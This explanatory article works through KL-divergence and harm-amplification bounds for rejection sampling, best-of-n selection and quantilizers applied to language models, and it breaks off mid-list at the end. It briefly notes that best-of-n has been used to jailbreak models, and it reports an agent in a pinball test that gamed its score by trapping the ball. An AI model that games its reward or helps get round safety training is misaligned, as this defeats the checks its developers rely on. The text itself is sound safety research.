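# KL divergence and harm-amplification bounds for rejection sampling and best-of-n selection

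## What do rejection sampling and best-of-n do, and how is the change measured?

Rejection sampling and best-of-n are procedures for choosing among a language model's outputs. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt and draws one at random, so the same prompt can produce a good reply on one try and a useless or dangerous one on the next. In rejection sampling, a program keeps drawing answers until one passes a test. In best-of-n, the program draws n answers, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Both procedures leave the model unchanged but alter how often different answers reach the user. One can bound this change without knowing what the test or score measures. Some bounds limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an average measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Others limit how much more likely selection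 can make any particular kind of output, including harmful kinds.

### The two procedures

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, define a language model as any map from prompts to probability distributions over responses. They also call it a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. A response is the whole text, made up of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). A 300-token reply is therefore a single outcome y with one probability P(y), which is usually very small.

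The reference policy P is the distribution before any selection. It depends on both the model and its sampling settings. For example, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, drew all their samples with a setting that cuts off the least likely next tokens, so P in their experiments is the distribution after that cut. The prompt stays fixed from here on. Sriraman and Block make the same simplification and note that one can average over prompts at the end.

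Rejection sampling draws an output from P and applies a pass/fail test. If the output passes, it is returned; otherwise it is discarded and a new one is drawn from P. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of generation algorithms, gives the example of JSON, a strict format for structured data. There are infinitely many valid JSON strings, so they can't all be listed, but a parser can check whether a given string is valid. Redrawing until the parser accepts a string samples from the model's own distribution restricted to valid strings. A valid string that was twice as likely as another before the test is still twice as likely after it.

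The acceptance probability p is the chance that one draw from P passes. The program needs 1/p draws on average (20 when p is 0.05), and no fixed number of draws guarantees a pass. When filtering out offensive text, Welbl and colleagues guarded against an endless loop by accepting a failing text with a very small probability. They note that if this probability is one in a hundred million, the program could still need a hundred million generations on average before it accepts anything for some prompts.

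Best-of-n instead draws a fixed number of outputs, n, independently from P, scores each one, and returns the output with the highest score. The scorer is usually a reward model, a second network that developers train on pairwise comparisons to predict which responses people prefer. The survey traces the idea to 2005 work on parsing sentences. The value of n varies widely. Welbl and colleagues used 4, while one experiment that the survey cites used 1,024 and got results competitive with a model trained on human preferences. The score can also favor harmful outputs. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, cite work that uses best-of-n as a jailbreak, a way of getting from a model what its developers trained it to refuse.

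Rejection sampling draws outputs until one passes a fixed test, so the number of draws varies and whether an output passes depends on that output alone. Best-of-n draws a fixed number of outputs and returns the best one, so the score an output needs depends on the others in its batch. If all n candidates are bad, it returns a bad one. Welbl and colleagues combined the two methods in their evaluations. They drew up to four continuations, stopped at the first with a toxicity score below 0.01, and returned the least toxic of the four if none scored that low.

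### One name, several procedures

Papers on this subject often use "rejection sampling" for procedures that reject nothing in the sense just described. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that many papers use the term for best-of-n, and they cite Meta's Llama 2 report as an example. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) gives another example, Anthropic's 2022 paper on its assistant, which uses the term for keeping the top k of N outputs. Welbl and colleagues present the two procedures as separate algorithms in an appendix, but a page later they head a passage on best-of-n "Best-of-K Rejection Sampling".

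The statistical meaning of "rejection sampling" came first, and Xiong and colleagues trace it to a 1951 paper by von Neumann. The method produces samples from a distribution Q when one can only draw from another distribution P. One draws y from P and accepts it with probability Q(y)/(M·P(y)), where M is a constant large enough to keep that fraction at or below one for every y. The accepted draws follow Q. A pass/fail test is the special case in which the fraction is always one or zero.

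*RewardBench 2* (2025) also uses "rejection sampling" for a training method, which samples completions for existing prompts, ranks them with a reward model to build a dataset, and trains the language model further on the good ones. This changes the language model's weights, whereas best-of-n does not.

Some of this mixing is understandable, because when answers are simply right or wrong, keeping the best and keeping what passes are nearly the same thing. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) makes this connection for mathematical reasoning, where it uses "best-of-n" to mean keeping all the responses with the correct answer. The two operations differ when scores are graded, but *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) still uses the phrase "best-of-N rejection sampling" for a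 pipeline that draws five candidate reasoning traces per case, applies a threshold and also ranks them. According to the paper's own analysis, the threshold seldom rejects anything and does little by itself, and the gain comes mainly from the ranking.

From here on, rejection sampling means drawing from P until an output passes a pass/fail test, and best-of-n means drawing n outputs from P and keeping the one with the highest score. Their KL divergences from P follow different formulas. For rejection sampling the divergence is −log p, where p is the probability that an output from P passes the test, while the formula for best-of-n depends on n.

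### Density ratio and KL divergence

Both procedures turn P into a new distribution over outputs, the selected distribution Q. The natural measure of change for a single output y is the density ratio, Q(y)/P(y). A ratio of 2 means that selection has made y twice as likely, and a ratio of zero means that y can no longer appear. Selection can only return an output sampled from P, so Q(y) is zero wherever P(y) is zero.

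KL divergence condenses all the density ratios into one number. Beirami and colleagues give the standard definition, which for a list of possible outputs is

KL(Q||P) = Σ Q(y) · log( Q(y)/P(y) ),

where the sum runs over all outputs y that Q can produce. In words: draw an output from Q, take the logarithm of its density ratio, and average over many such draws. The result is zero when Q and P are identical and positive otherwise.

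Suppose a user asks how to get a stain off bathroom tiles, and the model has only three possible replies: a vague one with probability 0.5, a detailed and safe one with probability 0.3, and a very detailed one with probability 0.2 that recommends mixing two cleaning products which together give off a toxic gas. The scorer rewards only detail, so the dangerous reply scores highest and the vague one lowest. Best-of-n with n = 2 returns the vague reply only if both draws are vague, which has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It returns the dangerous reply if at least one draw is dangerous, which has probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. It returns the safe reply with the remaining probability, 0.39.

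| Reply | P | Q | Density ratio Q/P | Q · log(Q/P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.173 |
| Detailed, safe | 0.30 | 0.39 | 1.3 | 0.102 |
| Detailed, dangerous | 0.20 | 0.36 | 1.8 | 0.212 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.141 |

The KL divergence is 0.141. The vague reply contributes a negative term because selection makes it rarer, but the total cannot be negative.

The change is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the same change is 0.141 nats or 0.203 bits. Beirami and colleagues use natural logarithms, and every logarithm below is natural too.

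The order of the two distributions also matters. KL(P||Q), which averages over draws from P instead of Q, is 0.150 nats in the example, close to KL(Q||P). With a filter, however, KL(P||Q) is infinite if the test removes any output that P could produce, because Q is zero there. KL(Q||P) stays finite in that case, and it averages over the outputs users receive. It also appears in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train a model to raise its reward minus a penalty proportional to KL(Q||P), with Q now standing for the trained model. Selection and training can therefore be plotted on the same axis, and Beirami and colleagues describe plots of reward or win rate against this divergence as the customary way to compare methods. They want the divergence to be small because they take a small value to imply that the reference policy's capabilities are largely preserved.

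Dividing the KL divergence by the length of the text gives a misleading measure of the change. Welbl and colleagues make this point about loss per token, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. A filter adds to the loss only once per document, so in a long document the increase per token is tiny, even if the filter is badly biased about which documents it lets through.

### Harmful events

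KL divergence doesn't depend on which outputs are harmful, so the 0.141 nats would be the same if the safe and dangerous replies swapped labels but kept their probabilities. Measuring harm therefore requires specifying the harmful outputs. A harmful event H can be any set of outputs. Its base rate ε is P(H), the probability that one draw from the reference policy lands in the set. Its amplification factor is Q(H)/P(H), the probability after selection divided by the probability before.

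Even with the same procedure and scorer, whether selection amplifies or reduces harm can depend on which replies count as harmful. In the bathroom example, if H contains only the dangerous reply, selection raises its probability from a base rate of 0.20 to 0.36, an amplification factor of 1.8. If H also includes the vague reply, because it leaves the user to experiment, selection lowers the probability of H from 0.70 to 0.61, a factor of 0.87.

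The definition of H doesn't require anyone to be able to write H down or recognise its members. This is useful because a practical measure of harm can be incomplete. The toxicity score that Welbl and colleagues worked with follows a definition of rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language, and they caution that it covers only one aspect of the harm a language model can do. But the definition of H leaves out some biases that, as they also note, show only statistically over many samples. If a model makes nearly every doctor in its stories a man, there may be no single story that belongs in H.

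People who write a test or train a scorer cannot list every bad output beforehand. Sriraman and Block explain that when n is large, best-of-n tends to find poor responses that the reward model rates highly. A bound that depended only on p or on n, and not on what the scorer measures or which outputs are harmful, would cover the harms that nobody thought to test for.

Such a limit can apply to how far selection moves the distribution on average, which KL divergence measures, or to how much it amplifies any single event, which requires the largest density ratio. An event's amplification factor is the average of its members' density ratios, weighted by their probabilities under P, so it can't exceed the largest ratio among them. *Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (2010) states the general fact that the largest amplification over all events equals the largest density ratio. *Rényi Divergence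 and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) places both measures in the family of Rényi divergences, with KL divergence at order one and the logarithm of the largest density ratio at order infinity. The same selection can still look quite different under the two measures. In the bathroom tiles example, 0.141 nats corresponds to a density ratio of about 1.15 (the geometric mean over draws from Q), while the reply that could poison somebody has become 1.8 times as likely.

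## What does keeping only outputs that pass a test cost in KL divergence?

Rejection sampling moves the distribution by exactly log(1/p) nats, where p is the acceptance probability. The proof follows the loop draw by draw. The program returns a particular passing output y on draw k if its first k − 1 draws all fail and draw k produces y, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(k−1) · P(y). Adding this up over every possible k gives

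Q(y) = P(y) · [1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + ...] = P(y)/p.

The density ratio is therefore 1/p for every output that passes and 0 for every output that fails. Every draw from Q passes, so the KL divergence is the average of a constant:

KL(Q||P) = Σ Q(y) · log(1/p) = log(1/p) = −log p.

If a fraction p of a model's outputs pass a test, getting one that passes takes 1/p draws on average. Keeping only passing outputs gives a KL divergence from the original model of ln(1/p), the natural logarithm of that average. This is 0.69 nats if half of the outputs pass, 4.6 nats if one in a hundred passes, and 13.8 nats if one in a million passes. Each halving of p doubles the average number of draws and adds 0.69 nats.

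The proof holds whatever the test looks for. In the bathroom example, the vague reply has probability 0.5 and the two detailed replies have a combined probability of 0.5. A filter that passes only the vague reply and a filter that passes only the detailed replies therefore both give a KL divergence of 0.69 nats. The first filter removes the reply that recommends the toxic mixture, while the second raises that reply's probability from 0.2 to 0.4.

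Beirami and colleagues call the procedure "rewind-and-repeat" and test whether the reward reaches a chosen threshold. They state the density ratio and the KL divergence as two lemmas. The second lemma also gives the win rate, the chance that a selected output outscores a fresh draw from P, with ties counting as half a win. It equals 1 − p/2, because the fresh draw misses the threshold and loses with probability 1 − p, and otherwise has an even chance. Beirami and colleagues credit the KL formula to Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), who derive it for any pass/fail constraint in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*. An older paper, *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, gives the formula as a first worked example, for any distribution conditioned on any event of positive probability.

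The reverse divergence, KL(P||Q), is infinite whenever p is below 1. This is because every rejected output adds a term P(y) · log(P(y)/0), which equals plus infinity by the usual convention, stated for instance in Csiszár's *A simple proof of Sanov's theorem* (2006). A filter that removes one output in a billion has a KL(Q||P) of about a billionth of a nat, but an infinite KL(P||Q). Fine-tuning, or training the model further on selected examples, doesn't create such terms because, as Kim and colleagues point out, it never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. The new model can therefore still produce every text the old one could.

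### No cheaper way to guarantee a pass

A developer could guarantee a pass by other means. The crudest is a model that always returns the same acceptable text. Let R be any distribution that produces only passing outputs, and let Q still be the result of rejection sampling. On passing outputs P(y) = p · Q(y), so

log(R(y)/P(y)) = log(R(y)/Q(y)) + log(1/p).

Averaging both sides over draws from R gives

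KL(R||P) = KL(R||Q) + log(1/p).

The term KL(R||Q) is never negative, and it is zero only when R and Q are the same distribution. Every method that guarantees a pass therefore has a KL divergence of at least log(1/p) from the reference policy, and only the output distribution of rejection sampling achieves this minimum. If one output in a million passes, any prompt, trained model or decoding rule that always passes is at least 13.8 nats from the reference policy.

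Replacing a rejected output can add only slightly more divergence than redrawing. Suppose a developer replaces the dangerous cleaning reply with the vague one. The vague reply then has probability 0.7 and the safe detailed one keeps its 0.3, for a divergence of 0.236 nats. Redrawing gives log(1/0.8), or 0.223 nats. The difference equals the KL divergence of the replacement distribution from the redrawing distribution.

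Other shortcuts produce a far larger KL divergence. Kim and colleagues discuss banning a word by deleting it from the list of possible next tokens at every step and rescaling the remaining probabilities. The output never contains the word, but openings that lead up to it stay as common as before. Their example is the word "malaria" after a sentence about mosquitoes raising the risk of something. Rejection sampling makes such openings rarer, because texts that begin that way often fail. As an invented example, suppose half of a model's texts open with the mosquito sentence, and "malaria" is the next word in nine out of ten of those and appears nowhere else. Then the probability of passing, p, is 0.55, and rejection sampling gives a KL divergence of 0.60 nats. Deleting the token makes each surviving mosquito text ten times as likely, so the KL divergence is half of log 10, or 1.15 nats.

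Rejection sampling preserves the relative odds of passing outputs, so Kim and colleagues argue that it leaves the model's knowledge undistorted among them. This is right for pairs of passing texts, but the overall share of true statements can still fall. If a model usually writes that potatoes were first cultivated in South America and occasionally writes that it was in Africa, a test that required the word "Africa" would reject the true sentence and keep the false one.

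The minimality result comes from a geometric theory of probability distributions in which KL divergence plays the role of squared distance. *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems* (Csiszár, 1975) defines the I-projection of a distribution on a convex set (one that contains every mixture of its members) as the member with the smallest divergence from that distribution. Any other member's divergence from the starting distribution is at least its divergence from the projection plus the projection's divergence from the starting distribution. The two sides are equal when a finite number of fixed averages define the set, which is analogous to Pythagoras' theorem. Csiszár credits Kullback with an earlier theorem of this kind, and constructs a set with infinitely many such constraints for which the equality fails. A pass/fail test is the simplest case, because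 requiring every output to pass fixes only one average, the share of outputs that pass, at 1.

The chance that n independent outputs from P all pass is p^n = exp(−n · log(1/p)), so the KL divergence, log(1/p), is also the exponential rate at which this chance shrinks as n grows. Sanov's theorem, the subject of Csiszár's 2006 paper, extends this result to much more general conditions on the makeup of a large sample. The chance of meeting such a condition falls exponentially, at a rate set by the smallest divergence from P among the distributions that meet it.

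### Can training reach the same distribution?

Q has the smallest KL divergence from the original model of any distribution that always passes, but a model cannot in general be trained to produce Q directly and skip the discarded drafts. Kim and colleagues prove this for models that write one token at a time in a reasonable amount of computation, assuming the standard conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. They consider a model that writes a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a test that checks the solution. Q then contains exactly the solvable puzzles with correct solutions. If a fast token-by-token model had that distribution, the probability it gave to a puzzle would show whether the puzzle had a solution, which would contradict the conjecture.

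Their practical proposal is to train a model A to approximate Q and then apply rejection sampling to A. Write B for the filtered version of A, and p_A for the probability that a draw from A passes. Putting A in place of P in the identity above gives

KL(Q||A) = KL(Q||B) + log(1/p_A).

Both terms on the right are at least zero, so training that reduces KL(Q||A) limits both the distortion and the number of wasted draws. Kim and colleagues tested this on texts that had to contain particular strings and on stories that had to move from a negative opening to a positive ending. They report a much higher acceptance rate than when filtering the original model, and an output distribution close to Q. The guarantee is less useful for limiting distance from the reference policy P, because KL(B||P) = KL(B||Q) + log(1/p), and a small KL(Q||B) doesn't force KL(B||Q) to be small.

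### The same value at every Rényi order

With a pass/fail test, the average change and the largest change are the same. For a positive order α other than 1, the Rényi divergence is

D_α(Q||P) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ Q(y)^α · P(y)^(1−α).

Rejection sampling gives each passing output probability Q(y) = P(y)/p, where p is the total probability of passing outputs under P. Each term Q(y)^α · P(y)^(1−α) in the Rényi divergence of order α is therefore P(y)/p^α, and these terms sum to p^(1−α). Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 gives −log p for every order α. The limits at order 1, which is KL divergence, and at order infinity, which is the logarithm of the largest density ratio, are also −log p.

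A filter is unusual in having the same Rényi divergence at every order. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* shows that the divergence never falls as the order rises, and that for most pairs of distributions it increases. In the bathroom example, best-of-2 has a divergence of 0.141 nats at order 1, 0.247 at order 2 and 0.588 at order infinity. The last figure corresponds to the dangerous reply becoming 1.8 times as likely. A filter with the same KL divergence would pass about 87% of outputs and make none of them more than 1.15 times as likely. For a filter, the KL divergence alone is therefore enough to calculate 1/p, the limit on how far it can amplify any harm.

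### Tests with an element of chance

Some tests don't give the same verdict every time. A second language model acting as judge, for example, may accept a text on one reading and reject it on the next. Let a(y) be the probability that the test accepts y, with fresh randomness on every draw. The acceptance probability is then p = Σ P(y) · a(y), and the loop returns y with probability Q(y) = P(y) · a(y)/p. The divergence becomes

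KL(Q||P) = log(1/p) + Σ Q(y) · log a(y).

Since a(y) is at most 1, its logarithm is at most zero. The second term is therefore never positive, and the KL divergence is at most log(1/p). The same term appears in Kim and colleagues' derivation, where it is zero because their test always gives the same answer for a given output.

The bound can be very loose. If the test ignores the text and accepts each draft at random with probability p = 0.01, log(1/p) is 4.6 nats, but the true divergence is zero because the accepted drafts have the same distribution as the original ones.

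A more realistic filter, like the one Welbl and colleagues used to avoid endless loops, occasionally passes an unacceptable output. Suppose 1% of outputs are acceptable and the filter always passes them, but it also passes any other output with probability one in a thousand. The acceptance probability rises from 0.01 to 0.01099, and the upper bound is 4.51 nats. The true divergence is only 3.89 nats, because roughly 9% of returned outputs are unacceptable. The filter rarely passes any one of them, but they are 99 times as common as acceptable outputs before filtering. Csiszár's 2006 paper contains a general rule that gives the same answer. If a procedure changes the total probabilities of a few groups of outputs but not the relative probabilities within each group, its KL divergence equals the divergence between the old and new group totals. Here the acceptable group's total probability rises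 from 1% to about 91%.

Von Neumann's version of rejection sampling also fits this formula. A draw passes with probability 1/M, where M is the constant in his acceptance rule, so the divergence is at most log M.

### Estimating the divergence by counting draws

The formula needs p, which a developer seldom knows in advance. Computing it exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all passing texts, and there are far too many of them. Beirami and colleagues found an estimator that needs only the number of draws. If draw M is the first to pass, the estimate is the harmonic number

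H(M−1) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(M−1),

with H(0) = 0. They prove that its average over many runs is exactly −log p. Their proof uses a power series for the harmonic numbers, but there is a shorter route. The term 1/i appears in the sum only if M is greater than i, which means that the first i draws all failed. This has probability (1 − p)^i. The average of the whole sum is therefore

(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + ...,

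which is the standard series for −log p.

Suppose that six runs on one prompt needed the following numbers of draws (the counts are invented).

| Run | Draws until a pass (M) | H(M−1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.83 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.72 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 6 | 2.28 |
| Average | 4.17 | 1.56 |

The estimate is 1.56 nats. If the true acceptance probability were 0.2, the divergence would be 1.61 nats. Averaging log M instead gives 1.19 nats here, and that method underestimates the divergence no matter how many runs one adds. For example, when p is 1/2, log M averages 0.51 nats, while the divergence is 0.69 nats.

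A single run gives an unreliable estimate, since any run that passes on the first draw gives zero. But the variance of H(M−1) is the sum of (1 − p)^i/i² over all i, which is below π²/6, or about 1.64, for every p. Averaging a hundred runs therefore brings the standard error down to 0.13 nats or less, even for a very strict test. Strict tests require more computation, however, because when p is one in a million, each run takes a million draws on average. If the test is random, H(M−1) still estimates log(1/p), which is then an upper bound on the divergence.

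The estimator also helps when p varies between prompts. Suppose a filter passes 99% of outputs on half of the prompts and 1% on the other half. Its overall pass rate on first draws is 50%, and computing the divergence from that rate gives 0.69 nats. The average divergence is 2.31 nats, because it is 4.6 nats on the prompts with a 1% pass rate and almost zero on the rest. Averaging H(M−1) over randomly chosen prompts, with one run for each, gives 2.31 in the long run.

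## How much more likely can a harmful output become after such a test?

A test that passes a fraction p of a model's outputs can make a harmful output at most 1/p times as likely, whatever the test looks for. If half of all outputs pass, the probability of harm can at most double. If one in twenty passes, it can grow at most twentyfold. To prove this, take any harmful event H with base rate ε. Rejection sampling gives each passing output the probability P(y)/p and each failing output zero, so adding up over the members of H gives

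Q(H) = P(H and pass)/p.

The harmful outputs that pass are only some of the harmful outputs, so P(H and pass) is at most ε. They are also only some of the passing outputs, so it is at most p. Therefore

Q(H) ≤ min(1, ε/p).

If every harmful output passes, Q(H) equals ε/p exactly. The bound becomes useless when the test is so strict that p ≤ ε. If one output in ten thousand is harmful before the test, a test that passes one output in twenty keeps the probability of harm at or below 0.002, but a test that passes one in ten thousand could pass only harmful outputs.

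Counting drafts also gives the bound. The program makes 1/p draws on average, and each draw is harmful with probability ε, so it produces ε/p harmful drafts on average. This holds even if harmful drafts are more likely to pass and end the run. The program can return a harmful output only if it has drawn at least one, and the probability of drawing at least one is at most the average number drawn. Best-of-n makes exactly n draws, so the same argument gives a factor of n.

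The bound also holds for randomized tests, because filtering with one still returns each output y with probability at most P(y)/p.

### When does a filter reduce harm?

The factor 1/p is the worst case, in which the test passes every harmful output. Bayes' rule gives the exact amplification factor:

Q(H)/P(H) = P(pass | H)/p,

where P(pass | H) is the share of harmful outputs that pass. Here are three cases for a test that passes 5% of all outputs, with a base rate of 0.0001.

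| Share of harmful outputs that pass | Amplification factor | Probability of harm after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 0.002 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.00002 |

A filter reduces harm only if harmful outputs pass less often than outputs in general. In the last row, the filter stops 99% of harmful outputs, but users still see a fifth as much harm as before because it also stops 95% of everything else. If a stricter filter passed 1% of harmful outputs and only 0.5% of all outputs, it would double the probability of harm. To tell whether a filter makes users safer, we therefore need to know p as well as the share of harmful outputs it catches.

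A test can also favor a harm that its designers never considered. Suppose a company asks a model for programs and keeps only those that run fast enough. Programs that skip a security check run faster, so 15% of the insecure ones pass, compared with 5% of all programs. Insecure programs are then three times as common among the programs the company keeps. To calculate that factor, the company would need a representative sample of the model's insecure programs and a way to recognize them, but it can calculate the upper limit of 20 from the overall pass rate alone.

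### Harms of different sizes

The bound on Q(H) counts every harmful output equally, but some harms are much worse than others. Let c(y) be the cost of output y, in any unit, and assume that it is never negative. Its average after filtering is

E_Q[c] = (1/p) · Σ P(y) · c(y), summed over the outputs that pass.

Adding the failing outputs back into the sum can only increase it, because none of their terms is negative. The full sum is the average cost under P, so

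E_Q[c] ≤ E_P[c]/p.

Setting c to 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for all others gives back the bound on Q(H).

For example, suppose one answer in ten thousand costs its reader $5,000 and one in a hundred costs $20. The average cost is $0.50 + $0.20, or $0.70 per answer. A test that passes one answer in twenty can raise the average to at most $14, and only if every costly answer passes.

### Quantilizers

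Jessica Taylor brought this guarantee into AI safety while she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI. Her paper *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, written for a 2016 workshop, is about agents that choose actions. Researchers often model an ideal agent as one that picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average score over the action's possible outcomes. The paper's abstract, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reprints, gives the example of an agent tasked with winning money on the stock market. If its utility function includes only the money, the agent has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

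Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts with a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It sorts the actions by expected utility and chooses at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. For a language model, the base distribution is the reference policy P and the actions are outputs, so a quantilizer is rejection sampling with a test that passes the top-scoring fraction q.

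The cutoff for the top fraction may fall partway through the probability of a single output. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019), which restates Taylor's definition and theorems, gives that output whatever probability remains after the higher-ranked outputs. In the bathroom tiles example, the dangerous reply ranks first with probability 0.2 and the safe detailed reply ranks second with 0.3, so the top 30% includes all of the dangerous reply's probability and a third of the safe reply's.

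A randomized test produces the same result. It always passes the dangerous reply, passes the safe one a third of the time and never passes the vague one, so its acceptance probability is 0.2 + 0.3/3 = 0.3. The dangerous reply then has probability 2/3, which is 3.33 times its old probability, and the safe reply has 1/3, or 1.11 times its old probability. In general, the test accepts the boundary output with probability

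a = (q − total probability ranked above it)/(its own probability).

The acceptance probability is then exactly q, and no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely. A single long text rarely has enough probability for the boundary to matter. But if the scorer gives whole-number marks from one to ten, many outputs can share the mark at the boundary. The test can then accept each of them with the same probability a, calculated from their total probability.

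Taylor's cost theorem applies to a cost that the designer doesn't know, but that is never negative and has an expected value of at most k under the base distribution. A q-quantilizer that draws from that distribution has an expected cost of at most k/q. In MIRI's examples, the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and that of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times. The proof is the inequality for E_Q[c] with q in place of p.

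### Why no other strategy has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal for a designer who knows nothing about the cost except that it is never negative and averages at most k under P. The argument, which *When to use quantilization* splits into two results, begins with the worst case for an arbitrary strategy S. Let t be the largest density ratio S(y)/P(y), and let y* be an output that has this ratio. Now suppose that y* has a cost of k/P(y*) and every other output costs nothing. The average cost is k under P and

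S(y*) · k/P(y*) = t · k

under S. No cost function that meets the conditions can do worse, because S makes no output more than t times as likely. To guarantee an average cost of at most k/q, a designer must therefore keep every density ratio at or below 1/q.

The q-quantilizer gives the highest average score within that limit. It raises the top-scoring output to 1/q times its old probability, then does the same for the next best, and continues until the probabilities add up to one. The last output it reaches gets whatever probability is left.

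A commenter in the online discussion *Explained simply quantilizers* considers the optimality theorem the important part of Taylor's work. The commenter thinks the general idea of staying close to a safe policy is less important and says developers already apply it when they penalize KL divergence in training. The commenter also suggests best-of-n as a simpler method that is almost as good as a quantilizer.

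A designer who knows more about the possible harms can do better than a quantilizer. In the bathroom example, anyone who knows that the mixture is toxic can remove that reply, whereas a 0.3-quantilizer returns it two times out of three. The theorem applies to harms that the designer can't identify.

The argument also shows why it is risky to choose outputs that P never produces. Such an output could do any amount of harm without changing the average under P, so a strategy that might choose it has no guarantee. Carey points out that this rules out many ways of combining imitation with optimization. If actions vary continuously, as the angle of a steering wheel does, any exact action can have a base probability of zero. A program that always picks the single action with the best weighted sum of score and similarity to human behavior then has no limit on its expected harm. For text, the expected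 harm is limited because any text that P can produce has a positive probability, but the limit can be enormous. If a program always returns one text with a probability of 10^−40 under P, the limit is 10^40 times the average harm under P.

### Choosing q

Reducing q raises the average score but also raises the limit on hidden cost. Suppose that nine outputs in ten score 0, the rest score 10, and hidden costs average 0.5 under P in the same units. Sampling from P gives an average of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 after costs. A 0.1-quantilizer returns only outputs that score 10, and its hidden cost averages at most 5, so its average after costs is at least 5. A 0.01-quantilizer also scores 10 on average, but its hidden cost could average as much as 50, so its average after costs could be as low as −40.

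*When to use quantilization* explains that quantilizing offers a better guarantee than imitation only if some fairly common actions score well above average. If every action has the same score, moving away from the base distribution risks more harm without improving the score.

### Hidden benefits can undo the cost guarantee

The cost theorem fails if outputs can also have benefits that the score misses. Suppose half of a model's outputs do $1 of unmeasured good and the other half do $1 of unmeasured harm, so the average cost is zero. A test that passes only the harmful half raises the average cost to $1, which is more than any multiple of the original average.

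Carey extends the theorem to hidden benefits of at most b per output. The idea is to add b to every cost so that none is negative, apply the bound, and subtract b again. The expected cost is then at most

k/q + b · (1/q − 1).

In the example, k is 0, b is $1 and q is 1/2, so the limit is $1, exactly what the test produces. If hidden benefits and hidden costs are both unlimited, Carey proves that only the base distribution has a guarantee. If hidden costs are limited but hidden benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either copying the base distribution or always taking the top-scoring action. The top-scoring action can fall short of its score by at most the largest hidden cost.

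The bound on Q(H) avoids this problem because it limits the probability of harm, without subtracting any benefits. A developer can still use it when unsure whether good and bad effects cancel out in the average.

Carey also tested quantilization in three simulated tasks, including a pinball video game in which players can score points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey treated this as cheating and deducted points for it, so the hidden part of the reward was never positive, as Taylor's theorem requires. An agent trained on the game score alone learned the trick. Carey then trained networks to copy the highest-scoring games from 380 recorded games. After the deductions, these networks scored better than the agent but somewhat worse than a network that copied all the games.

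Quantilizers beat the optimizing agents in all three of the paper's tasks, but they did somewhat worse than plain imitation in two of them. They clearly beat imitation only in the third, a simulated hopping robot, where q was 0.01 and Taylor's assumption about hidden rewards didn't hold. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore only partly right. The results don't contradict the theorem, which limits hidden costs but doesn't guarantee that a quantilizer will outperform imitation.

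Carey also notes that the networks only approximated quantilizers, while the guarantee applies to the exact distribution. Rejection sampling from a language model doesn't have this problem, because every draft comes from P itself.

### Retrying each prompt is different from filtering a pool

The bound can be badly wrong if one uses the wrong p. So far the prompt has been fixed, but a real system answers many prompts, and their pass rates can vary greatly. Suppose users send two prompts equally often. On the easy prompt, 90% of outputs pass and none are harmful. On the hard prompt, one output in a thousand passes, one in two thousand is harmful, and every harmful output passes.

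A hard prompt of this kind might be a request for a source that doesn't exist. The model nearly always responds that it can't find one, but only answers with a citation pass the test. Half of the few outputs that pass contain a harmful fabrication.

A developer can apply the test in two ways. One who is building a dataset might draw one answer per request, pool the answers and discard the failures. One who has to answer every user might instead retry each prompt until an output passes. The results below are for a million requests, half for each prompt.

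| | No filter | Discarding from a pool | Retrying each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to the easy prompt | 500,000 | 450,000 | 500,000 |
| Answers to the hard prompt | 500,000 | 500 | 500,000 |
| Harmful answers | 250 | 250 | 250,000 |
| Share of answers that are harmful | 0.00025 | 0.00055 | 0.25 |
| Amplification factor | 1 | 2.2 | 1,000 |

With either method, half of the accepted answers to the hard prompt are harmful. Discarding failures from the pool removes nearly all the answers to the hard prompt, so they make up only about 0.1% of the dataset. Retrying produces as many answers to the hard prompt as to the easy one, but it takes an average of a thousand draws to get each hard-prompt answer.

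For the pool, the correct p is the overall pass rate, (0.9 + 0.001)/2 = 0.4505, which gives a limit of 2.2. For retrying, each prompt has its own limit of 1/p, where p is that prompt's pass rate. If every harmful output passes, the overall amplification factor is the average of these limits, weighted by each prompt's share of the original harm. All the harm in the example comes from the hard prompt, so the factor is 1,000. A developer who doesn't know which prompts the harm comes from has to use the lowest pass rate of any prompt.

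Other averages can make retrying look much safer than it is:

- The overall pass rate suggests a limit of 2.2.
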